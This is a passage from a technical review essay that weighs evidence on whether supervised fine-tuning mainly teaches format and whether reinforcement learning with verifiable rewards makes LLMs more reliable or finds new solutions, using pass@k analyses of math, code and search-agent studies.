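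These results show how little information adaptation can need, but not what kind of information it is. A 151-kilobyte file can hold far more than a formatting rule. The measure also does not count the computation used to find the program, so a small set of weight changes would count as superficial even if a long run of reinforcement learning had produced it.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate style from deeper changes. They froze all of Llama 2 except its output layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities, and trained that layer to imitate the finished chat version. This training could change which words the model chose, but not how its other layers processed a given text.

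| Model | Base, GSM8K | New output layer only | Full chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |

The new output layer recovered an average of 58% of the gain in arithmetic and all of the gain in avoiding toxic and unsafe responses.

One of their examples shows how a change of style can improve arithmetic. The question asks for the total cost of 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, the model wrote out each multiplication correctly but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat version got the correct total, 694. Writing the steps out gave the model the intermediate results it needed, but didn't make it reliable at adding them. Llama 2's chat version had also been through reinforcement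 learning from human feedback, so the 58% reflects all of its later training, not just SFT.

### Wrong solutions followed by reinforcement learning

A more direct test is to fine-tune a model on wrong solutions. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) did this with OLMo-2-1B, a base model with about a billion parameters, then trained it with GRPO on GSM8K.

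To make the mistakes realistic, they collected 601 wrong solutions from a preliminary GRPO run and sorted them by hand. Six types of error covered 93.5% of them. A program then introduced one of these errors into a correct solution and recalculated the lines that followed. In the first step of the baker's problem, the errors could look like this:

| Error | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
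| None | 6 × 12 = 72 | 72 − 45 = 27 |
| Calculation | 6 × 12 = 75 | 75 − 45 = 30 |
| Invented number | 6 × 310 = 1,860 | 1,860 − 45 = 1,815 |
| Wrong operator | 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 45 = −44.5 |
| Wrong number from the problem | 6 × 45 = 270 | 270 − 45 = 225 |
| Added step | 6 × 12 × 6 = 432 | 432 − 45 = 387 |
| Forgotten step | 6 = 6 | 6 − 45 = −39 |

The researchers placed the error in either the first or the last equation and corrupted from 10% to 100% of 6,913 solutions, in steps of 10 percentage points. They also varied whether the reasoning, the final answer or both were wrong. With one uncorrupted set, this gave 361 versions of the SFT data.

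The main measure was pass@2. After SFT alone, accuracy was 43.61% when the training solutions were correct and averaged 13.80% when all of them were corrupted. GRPO raised the average to about 60% at every level of corruption. After GRPO, the worst configuration scored only 1.83 points below the one whose SFT used correct solutions. Accuracy after SFT barely correlated with accuracy after GRPO, partly because the final scores differed so little.

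Misra and colleagues then replaced the solutions with three-line examples containing a single sum. In one of the wrong examples, the sum is 655 + 115, and both the working and the final answer give 26. The numbers of SFT updates in the table below are calculated from their settings of four passes over the data in batches of four.

| SFT data | SFT updates | Accuracy after GRPO (pass@2) |
|---|---|---|
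| 6,913 correct full solutions | about 6,900 | 60.71% |
| 8 correct three-line examples | 8 | 60.93% |
| 8 wrong three-line examples | 8 | 69.30% |
| None | 0 | 35.00% |

In one study, nearly all sets of 8 to 256 three-line examples led to higher accuracy than any of the 361 sets of full solutions. The study concludes that SFT establishes form, and that the model discovers how to reason during reinforcement learning.

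The recovery from corrupted data is convincing for this model and dataset, but it is weaker evidence that SFT teaches only form, because the corrupted solutions still contained a lot of sound reasoning. Of the six types of error, only the calculation error produces a false equation. In the others, the arithmetic in every line is right, and the mistake is in what is being calculated. Accuracy after SFT fell furthest when the reasoning was correct and only the final answer was wrong. A model trained on such examples may still work out the right number but write down a different one, and GRPO can correct this without teaching any arithmetic.

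The advantage of three-line examples over full solutions is also hard to interpret. Training on full solutions involved several hundred times as many updates and took about 1.9 GPU-hours, compared with less than 0.01 for the three-line examples. Misra and colleagues suggest that so much training on one kind of solution may have narrowed what GRPO then explored. Comparing eight sums with eight full solutions would have been fairer. Training on eight wrong sums also led to a score more than eight points higher than training on eight correct ones. There is no obvious reason for this, which suggests a good deal of chance variation between runs.

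The model without SFT scored 35.00% partly because the verifier accepted an answer only after an exact marker. Misra and colleagues found this model's outputs poorly formatted, so some of its failures may have been correct solutions in the wrong layout. With 32 attempts per problem, it reached 80.1%, less than ten points behind the models with SFT. Some of those successes may have been luck, but it could evidently solve most of the problems. SFT raised the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) by as much as 39 points.

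GSM8K is easy by current standards, and OLMo-2-1B solved 22% of its problems with one attempt at each before any of this training. GRPO therefore had correct answers to reinforce from the start. On problems that a base model almost never solves, the content of the SFT examples could matter much more.

### Wrong content and broken structure

Harder problems and longer traces make it easier to tell structure from style. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, then repeated the training with damaged versions of the traces, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

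| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All sentences with words such as "wait" at risk of removal | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, final explanation kept | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

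Training on traces with wrong answers gave two thirds of the improvement that training on correct ones did. Most of the difference came from AIME 2024, where accuracy was 40% with correct traces and 30% with wrong ones. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so that gap is three problems and could be chance.

The starting model had already been through instruction tuning and could lay out an answer, so its gain of nearly ten points must have come mainly from something other than format. The results with damaged traces suggest that it came from the structure of the traces. Shuffling the steps kept every sentence but eliminated the gain. Models trained on shuffled traces copied the wording of careful reasoning but not the reasoning itself. Over 92% of their responses began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Deleting two thirds of the steps also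 produced a model that used such words 45 times as often as the starting model but was less accurate.

Accuracy collapsed when Li and colleagues replaced every digit, so their claim that the content of individual steps has minimal impact is too strong. One likely reason for the collapse is that a model can learn despite a lot of random noise as long as the correct digit remains the most common. If each digit has a 70% chance of being replaced by a random one from 0 to 9, the original still appears 37% of the time, and each alternative only 7%. At full replacement, all ten digits are equally likely, so the model can't learn from them which one is correct.

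Correct content was not enough either. Fine-tuning on short solutions from a standard mathematics dataset lowered accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from the starting model's 84.8% to 70.4%, while fine-tuning on the long traces raised it to 89.2%.

A similar pattern appears in base models. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned three of them on either solutions written by people or solutions from a larger model, Gemma-2-27B-IT. On the MATH benchmark, Gemma-2-2B reached 23% with the larger model's solutions and 17% with the human ones. Even the larger model's solutions with wrong final answers worked better than the human ones. The paper suggests that the synthetic text was easier to learn because it was closer to what the smaller models would write themselves. Having a language model paraphrase the human solutions also helped, which supports this explanation.

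Correctness mattered far more on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver must make a target number from three or four given numbers. The base models solved almost none of these puzzles before training.

| Base model | After SFT on wrong solutions | After SFT on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18% | 34% |

Chandra and colleagues reported the highest test accuracy reached during training, so all these scores are somewhat inflated, but the gap between the columns is still large. The models learned about twice as much from correct solutions as from wrong ones, which still helped because they obeyed the rules of the puzzle and showed how to try combinations.

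Whether SFT still works on traces with wrong answers is a poor test of whether it teaches only format. A long trace can contain dozens of useful steps before a wrong final answer, and a model can learn from all of them. The claim that SFT teaches only format could still be true if "format" included the structure of these steps, but the term would then cover much of what makes reasoning correct.

### Learning from a stronger model

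Distillation provides the clearest cases of SFT teaching more than format. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo and colleagues trained two copies of the base model Qwen2.5-32B. One received more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems. The other received only SFT, on the 800,000 examples from the full R1 pipeline.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
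|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| SFT on R1's outputs | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Format can't explain this difference, because ten thousand steps of reinforcement learning would have been enough for the first copy to learn any layout the verifier required. Greater consistency doesn't seem to explain it either. When Guo and colleagues took the most common of 64 answers to each AIME problem, the first copy's score rose to 60.0% and the distilled copy's to 83.3%, so the gap hardly narrowed.

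The result contradicts the claim that SFT mainly teaches format, but it doesn't show that SFT is better than reinforcement learning, because the reasoning in the examples came from a much larger model trained with reinforcement learning. The reasoning in Dev3's examples also came from reinforcement learning.

The advantage of distillation over reinforcement learning alone also varies a great deal. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares results from DeepSeek and Mistral. DeepSeek's distilled model averaged 71.55, against 58.45 for the one trained only with reinforcement learning. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model averaged 60.71 after distillation from the larger Magistral Medium, and 58.91 after reinforcement learning alone.

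A higher score could still mean that distillation makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve. Li and colleagues found some evidence for this by testing several models on an olympiad benchmark before and after SFT on 17,000 traces from R1. After SFT, the models solved about as many problems in one attempt as they had within 2 to 16 attempts before (pass@2 to pass@16). Llama-3.1-8B, which had solved fewer than 10% of the problems within eight attempts before SFT, gained little. The original models kept improving with up to 128 attempts, so on average the fine-tuned models had not exceeded what the originals could reach.

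In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025), Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues looked for new solutions more directly. They sampled 256 answers to each problem from AIME and AMC, another American mathematics competition. They grouped answers with similar text and counted the groups that reached the right result. Models distilled from R1 produced more distinct correct groups than their base models but kept many of the wrong ones. Reinforcement learning mostly removed wrong groups and, in most of the models, some correct ones too. The researchers take this as a reason to use SFT before reinforcement learning, since SFT adds ways to reach the answer and reinforcement learning can then remove the bad ones.

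Two features of the experiment weaken this conclusion. The method compares strings of characters, so two groups may contain the same mathematical idea in different words. The models had also learned from different data, so it is hard to separate the effect of SFT from that of R1's traces. Matsutani and colleagues also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a much smaller set with one trace per problem and saw the same pattern. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on DeepSeek's large dataset, though the smaller set also came from a strong reasoning model.

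Some of the additional correct solutions may also have come from allowing longer answers. The base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters could write at most 4,096 tokens, while their distilled versions could write up to 16,000. But distillation also added correct solutions for the 14-billion-parameter model, whose base version didn't have the 4,096-token limit.

The teacher's traces must also suit the student. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that SFT on another model's reasoning traces can reduce capability, measured mainly on GPQA Diamond. Chandra and colleagues' results suggest a possible cause, which is that a model learns less easily from text far from what it would write itself.

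### When the claim holds

SFT comes closest to teaching only format when it uses few examples and the model can already solve many of the problems within a few attempts. Eight arithmetic examples were enough to prepare OLMo-2-1B for GRPO on school arithmetic because the model needed to learn little more than the format. A hundred examples may be enough to teach markers and style, but training on thousands of worked solutions can keep improving the model's reasoning, as it did for Llama-3 8B.

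The claim that supervised fine-tuning mainly teaches format fails when the examples contain useful reasoning that the model seldom produces. Long traces from a teacher such as R1 can supply this reasoning if the student is strong enough to use them. Correct solutions to Countdown supplied it even for small models, so whether the claim holds doesn't depend on size alone. A larger model may need less help with familiar problems but still have much to learn from a stronger teacher on hard ones.

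Mistakes in the SFT examples may do little lasting harm if reinforcement learning follows and the model can find enough correct answers to reinforce. In Misra and colleagues' experiment, fully corrupted solutions lowered average accuracy by about 30 points before GRPO and by no more than half a point after it. When SFT is the last stage, as it was for DeepSeek's distilled models, no later training repairs the damage.

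## What reinforcement learning adds: usable answers, reliability and new solutions

A model can score higher after reinforcement learning for three reasons. It may already have been working out that the baker has 27 rolls left but writing the number where the verifier didn't check, in which case training makes the answer usable. It may have reached 27 in one attempt out of ten and now reach it in nine, which is a gain in reliability. Or it may never have reached 27 in any practical number of attempts before, in which case training has produced a new solution.

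Usable answers, reliability and new solutions all raise pass@1, so this usual score doesn't distinguish between them. Regrading the same outputs with a more lenient verifier shows how much of a gain comes from usable answers. Sampling each problem many times before and after training helps separate reliability from new solutions.

Whether the common account of the training stages is accurate depends on how much of RLVR's gain comes from usable answers, reliability and new solutions. If RLVR mostly makes answers usable, it does the job that SFT has in that account. If it mostly improves reliability, earlier training supplied the competence, which fits the account. If it produces new solutions, some of the competence comes from RLVR itself.

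### Answers the verifier can read

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO and graded its outputs in two ways. Strict grading matched the training reward, which required the right number inside answer tags or a box. Lenient grading checked only whether the model reached the right number. They also recorded the tag rate, the share of outputs with a valid marker around the answer, whether or not the answer was right.

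| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before reinforcement learning, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Strict accuracy more than tripled, while lenient accuracy rose by 3.3 points. The confidence intervals imply a test of about 120 problems, so the lenient gain is about four problems. In one of the paper's examples, the untrained model correctly gets 7 but leaves off the tags. The trained model does essentially the same arithmetic and includes the tags.

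The steering in the last row changed the model's internal state without any reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained one autoencoder on states from every checkpoint of the run so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout. About ten features changed substantially. The strengthened ones responded mainly to arithmetic operators, LaTeX delimiters and breaks between steps, and the weakened ones to things like the objects and units in a problem. They then added the strengthened features to the untrained model's state as it generated text.

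According to the abstract, steering recovered around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The scores in the table suggest that it recovered all of the gain, though the steered model leads the one trained with reinforcement learning by only two problems. Doubling the best dose reduced strict accuracy to zero.

This run was short, and its learning rate fell during training. When Du and colleagues continued for another 2,000 steps at a constant rate, lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the untrained model in the same comparison. The tag rate rose from 10.8% to 98.3%, and strict accuracy from 5.0% to 40.8%. If only the tag rate had changed, strict accuracy would have reached about 29.5%. Roughly two thirds of the gain in strict accuracy therefore came from producing usable answers, and the rest from reaching the right number more often.

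Format also changed first. About 86% of the feature strengthening happened in the first 50 steps, so an evaluation after a short run will mostly measure how well the model has learned to format its answers.

Two of the paper's other experiments suggest that the remaining gain is of a different kind. In one, a trained model's lenient accuracy on GSM8K fell from 35.8% to 24.2% when a set of features that seemed to support arithmetic was removed, while removing a set of format features changed it by less than a point. But activating the arithmetic features in the untrained model added only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. A fixed change to the model's internal state therefore couldn't reproduce most of what training did for arithmetic.

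The other experiment put a few worked examples in the prompt. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that reinforcement learning achieved without examples. On the harder MATH-500 benchmark, the examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% for reinforcement learning. A good prompt could therefore provide nearly all of the gain from training on the easier problems, but only about a third of it on the harder ones.

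### Gains from uninformative rewards

Some models improve even when the reward doesn't favor correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and rewarded its rollouts at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. In the first version of the paper, they also reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding answers that matched incorrect labels and 13.8 points from rewarding format alone.

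Random rewards produced a larger improvement than format rewards did, so something besides layout must have been improving. The last figure therefore can't be taken as the share of the improvement that comes from layout.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clip, which limits how far each update can move a token's probability. Random rewards push a probability up about as often as down, and without the clip these pushes would cancel on average. With ε = 0.2, the clip stops a token that starts at 90% from falling further once it is below 72%, but it never stops the token from rising, because the upper limit would be 108%. A token that starts at 5% is limited in both directions, at 6% and 4%. Training therefore favours whatever the model was already likely to write. If the model's habits are good, it becomes more accurate without learning which answers are right.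 *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probabilities.

Other researchers suspect data contamination, meaning that the benchmark problems were already in the model's pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this area to such contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers, and traces this switch to particular layers. Its tests treat a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before RLVR and right afterwards, which assumes part of what the tests are meant to show.

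The explanations are compatible, because recalling a familiar solution could be one of the habits that the clip strengthens. Either way, the model must already have had the ability, and a prompt can bring out much of it without training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a web page by the same team, describes a "spurious prompt" that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt.

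According to the same page, the benefit of spurious rewards doesn't generalise to models outside the Qwen family. The finding is therefore mainly a reason for caution about experiments on Qwen models, which many studies in this field rely on, rather than a fact about RLVR. Without a control run on random rewards, a higher score for a Qwen model doesn't show that it learned from the verifier.

### Solutions the model could already sample

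*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of RLVR's benefit is reliability. It uses pass@k to compare models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The mathematics models were mostly versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on GSM8K and the MATH training set and rewarded only for correct answers.

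The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Two other trained models, chosen for their strong results on AIME 2024, began with a lead of nearly 30% on that benchmark, but their base models also passed them as the number of attempts grew.

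To see how the curves can cross, suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its pass@128 falls from 99.9% to 50%. Zhu and colleagues found that training on successes can cause this kind of loss because it concentrates probability on a few ways of answering.

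Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base models were to generate the trained models' reasoning, and concluded that the base models could already produce it. In their view, RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions within its existing range, and often narrows that range. The gain in reliability was also incomplete, since all six reinforcement learning algorithms they compared left pass@1 far below the base model's pass@256.

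Du and colleagues found the same thing on a smaller scale. They took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning, when it always chose the most probable token, and right afterwards. They then sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, and it solved all 29 at least once. But it solved these problems in 23.5% of single attempts when sampled at random, so they were not very hard for it, and the test provides little evidence about problems that are.

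Verma (2026) draws a firm conclusion from an even smaller test in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. After 200 steps of RLVR on Qwen3-14B, pass@1 on 30 mathematics problems rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, or from 20 problems solved to 19. Verma titled his chapter on this run "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand" and cancelled a longer run because of the result. The drop in pass@64 is consistent with Yue and colleagues' much larger comparison but adds little to it, and Verma calls it decisive only for his own set-up.

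His analysis of individual tokens is more informative. He had the original model continue 32 mathematics prompts by 64 tokens each, and measured how much training had changed the probability of every token. The half of the tokens about which the original model was less certain accounted for 99.8% of the total change, and the least certain 5% accounted for about half of it. This suggests that reinforcement learning acts mainly where the model could plausibly have continued in different ways. The pattern is partly expected from any training of this kind, because the gradient is very small on a token whose probability is already near 1.

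### Successes by luck

The argument from crossing curves assumes that a model which gets a problem right once in 1,024 attempts has some ability to solve it. For many mathematics benchmarks, this isn't safe. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guesses uniformly among them, without reading the question, has this chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{1024}\approx 64\%$$

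A model can often do better than uniform guessing, because the question makes some answers more likely than others. The table compares two kinds of guessing with a model that finds a sound solution in 1% of attempts.

| Attempts | Guessing among 1,000 answers | Guessing among 50 likely answers | Sound solution in 1% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% | 1% |
| 64 | 6% | 73% | 47% |
| 256 | 23% | 99% | 92% |
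| 1,024 | 64% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At 1,024 attempts, pass@k no longer separates a model that makes educated guesses from one that occasionally solves the problem. Guessing also favours the base model, because its answers vary more and so cover more of the possibilities. A trained model that has settled on one wrong answer will repeat it.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of attempts, and it produced at least one sound solution for 24 of them. AIME 2024 had seven such problems. One was ambiguous, and the model produced at least one sound solution for five of the other six. These checks show that luck doesn't account for all of the rare successes, but six competition problems are too few to estimate how many it does account for.

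In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated the check. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the reasoning are correct. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged each trace several times, and the team inspected some of its decisions by hand. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained with RLVR on about 17,000 mathematics problems.

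The crossing curves appeared again with ordinary pass@k. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead of the base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended and so can't have been in that data.

The gap doesn't appear on every benchmark. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model could solve most problems with sound reasoning given enough attempts, and the two models ended up with similar scores. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which included only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva has many physics problems and free-form answers.

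Their result depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model. A model trained with reinforcement learning may write traces in which the judge can't find the mistake, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. To get evidence that doesn't rely on the judge's verdicts, they also fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen2.5-32B on traces from different stages of the RLVR run, using the same questions each time. Traces from later in the run produced better models, and those from the finished model brought a copy close to the finished model's own pass@1. Training on filtered correct answers from the base model didn't have the same effect. The reasoning had evidently improved in ways that a single round of selection from the base model's attempts could not match.

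Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for the final answer should favour sound reasoning. Let s be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning. Suppose that a sound rollout gets the right answer with probability α, and an unsound one with a smaller probability β. The overall success rate is then p = sα + (1 − s)β. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-s)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\qquad\qquad \text{unsound: } -\frac{s(\alpha-\beta)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

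If 20% of the attempts at the baker's problem are sound, α is 90% and β is 10%, sound rollouts get an average advantage of +1.46 and unsound ones get −0.36. Training therefore favours sound reasoning as long as it leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, even though the verifier never examines the reasoning.

This is an argument about reliability. If s is zero, training has no sound rollout to reinforce, and the formula gives no reason to expect one to appear. The theorem covers only the problems in training, as the paper says, and guarantees nothing about new ones.

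### Problems that become solvable

Programming is a cleaner test of new solutions, since a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of unit tests by luck. Wen and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with AceReason-Nemotron-7B, the same model after further RLVR. On most versions of the LiveCodeBench benchmark, AceReason-Nemotron-7B kept a clear lead at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. A second model trained from the same starting point also kept its lead, which came entirely from the medium and hard problems.

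Yue and colleagues had reported that starting models overtake trained ones in programming too, including when the trained model was built on DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled model. The disagreement is therefore not fully explained by differences between mathematics and programming, or between base and distilled models. The particular training run seems to matter a good deal.

One proposal is that most runs are too short. *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, reports that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model solves. Verma describes the recipe as more steps, a broad mix of tasks and periodic resets of the reference model. The resets let the model drift further than the KL penalty would otherwise allow. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team saw new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss of pass@k. In Du and colleagues'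 run, lenient accuracy rose noticeably only after longer training. This fits the view that duration matters, but the model may have got more answers right on the first attempt without finding new solutions.

A longer run doesn't by itself help with problems so hard that every rollout fails, because they give GRPO no signal. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to bring such problems within reach in three rounds, each with the same steps:

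1. They sampled the current model up to 256 times on every training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took.
2. They chose 10 problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it had just failed to solve in 256. A teacher model wrote detailed solutions to these, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on them.
3. They ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty for the model, leaving out the easiest ones when it could already solve them reliably.

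They tested five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. The table shows the change in pass@256 compared with the starting model, averaged over the three benchmarks and calculated from the paper's scores.

| Starting model | Plain RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −5.0 | +11.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +14.2 | +17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −14.9 | +7.0 |
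| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | +2.0 | +5.8 |
| Average | −0.5 | +9.8 |

The average change for plain RLVR is close to zero, but one model gained a lot and another lost just as much. These results don't fit well with the claim that RLVR narrows what a model can solve, or with the claim that it leaves this unchanged.

Cai and colleagues also counted the problems that each model failed to solve in 256 attempts. Before training, these totaled 538 across the five models. Training with the curriculum made 226 of them solvable, but the total fell only to 350, so the models must have lost 38 problems they could solve before. These counts are approximate at best. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the paper lists 86 unsolved problems before training, while its pass@256 scores imply 53.

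One reason not to credit reinforcement learning with the whole gain is that the teacher may have contributed to it. The teacher supplied only about 20 solutions per round, but they were for exactly the problems that the model couldn't solve, and distillation alone can teach a model new solutions. Running the same fine-tuning without GRPO would have shown how much the teacher contributed.

Some of the starting scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is a distilled reasoning model that Wen and colleagues considered good enough to judge competition mathematics. In Cai and colleagues' tests, it scored 0% on AIME 2024 and 15.2% on MATH-500 with one attempt per problem. A length limit that cut off its reasoning, or a verifier that missed its answers, would explain these scores better than a lack of ability. If so, some of the problems that became solvable may be further cases of answers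 becoming usable.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, looked for new solutions in a setting where the model can search for information. More attempts can't always make up for fewer searches. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the model must first find out who the director is and then look that person up. They measured PASS@(k,T), the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts with up to T rounds of search each.

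They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions, rewarding exact matches with the reference answer. They trained another with SFT on scripted expert searches for the same questions. The test included 100 "bridge" questions like the one about the director and allowed up to five searches per attempt.

| Attempts per question | Starting model | After GRPO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
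| 1 | 36.3% | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| 4 | 53.5% | 54.1% | 48.9% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 69.0% | 64.1% |
| 64 | 77% | 81% | 73% |

These curves cross in the opposite direction to Yue and colleagues'. The GRPO model was slightly worse than the starting model with a single attempt but overtook it as the number of attempts grew. In 64 attempts, it solved five bridge questions that the starting model had not, and failed on one that the starting model had solved. On all five, the starting model had found the first piece of information but failed to use it in a successful second search.

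Zhai and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do. But if training had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. The lead also depended on when they stopped training. At step 850 of 1,000, the GRPO model solved 78 bridge questions, only one more than the starting model. On mathematics problems without search, which it was not trained on, it gained three and lost three.

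The evidence for an advantage over SFT is stronger. GRPO solved nine bridge questions that SFT did not, and SFT solved one that GRPO did not. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The SFT model tried an average of 15 different sequences of queries per question, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for the GRPO model. Its narrower search may be due more to the scripted examples, which all followed one of two templates, than to SFT in general.

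Zhai and colleagues conclude that the GRPO model solved more questions because training shifted probability between strategies that the starting model already had. Yue and colleagues describe the same mechanism but use it to argue that RLVR adds no new ability.

### One success in a million attempts

The two teams can agree on the mechanism but disagree on the conclusion because "already able" has no fixed meaning. Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once given unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this includes every problem, because a language model gives every token some probability and so will eventually produce every correct solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even picking tokens at random would eventually do the same, but reply that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical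 number to run.

The sampling settings also affect which solutions a model can produce. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the models chose each token from only the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. This rule gives some solutions a probability of exactly zero, and a looser setting would make them possible again without changing the weights.

If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, whether this reflects ability depends partly on how often chance alone would succeed. A random guess opens a six-digit lock one time in a million, so a correct guess doesn't show that the guesser knew the code. But random text would essentially never produce a page of correct proof, so a model that does so once in a million attempts must already have most of the ability it needs. In practice the model still can't solve the problem, because someone would have to pay for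 the million attempts and then pick out the correct one.

The missing part may be small. For example, a solution might depend on 20 choices, each of which the model makes correctly half the time. The model would then get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each choice to 97%, it solves the problem in 54% of attempts. The model could already make each choice correctly, but making them more reliably lets it solve a problem it almost never solved before. If reinforcement learning works like this, we would expect training to act mostly on uncertain tokens, as Verma found.

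RLVR could hardly learn those choices from this problem alone. With eight rollouts per group, about one group in 125,000 would contain a success. A very large run can do some searching for such rare successes, and Beam's produced more than 100 million rollouts, but such a run has to divide its rollouts among many problems. It is more practical to train on easier problems that reward the same choices a few at a time. Another option is to use teacher solutions, as Cai and colleagues did.

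A claim that a model has found new solutions therefore needs to state how many attempts the starting model was given. A solution that the starting model finds in 1% of attempts has a 53% chance of not appearing in 64 attempts. With a few hundred attempts, the starting model might well have solved some of the five bridge questions that Zhai and colleagues count as newly solvable. Those would then be gains in reliability by Yue and colleagues' standard, though they would still be new to anyone limited to 64 attempts.

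## Transfer to unfamiliar problems and loss of old skills

Training on one kind of problem also changes how a model handles others. After practising on problems like the baker's, a model could be tested on a harder problem that takes five steps instead of two, or on one with a changed rule, such as a note in the prompt that a dozen means 13. The test could also change the problem's appearance, by using a photograph of the worksheet instead of its text, or switch to an unrelated task, such as a history question. A model can cope with one of these changes and fail on another, so the claim that a training method "generalises" means little unless the kind of change is specified.

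### Changed rules and changed appearance

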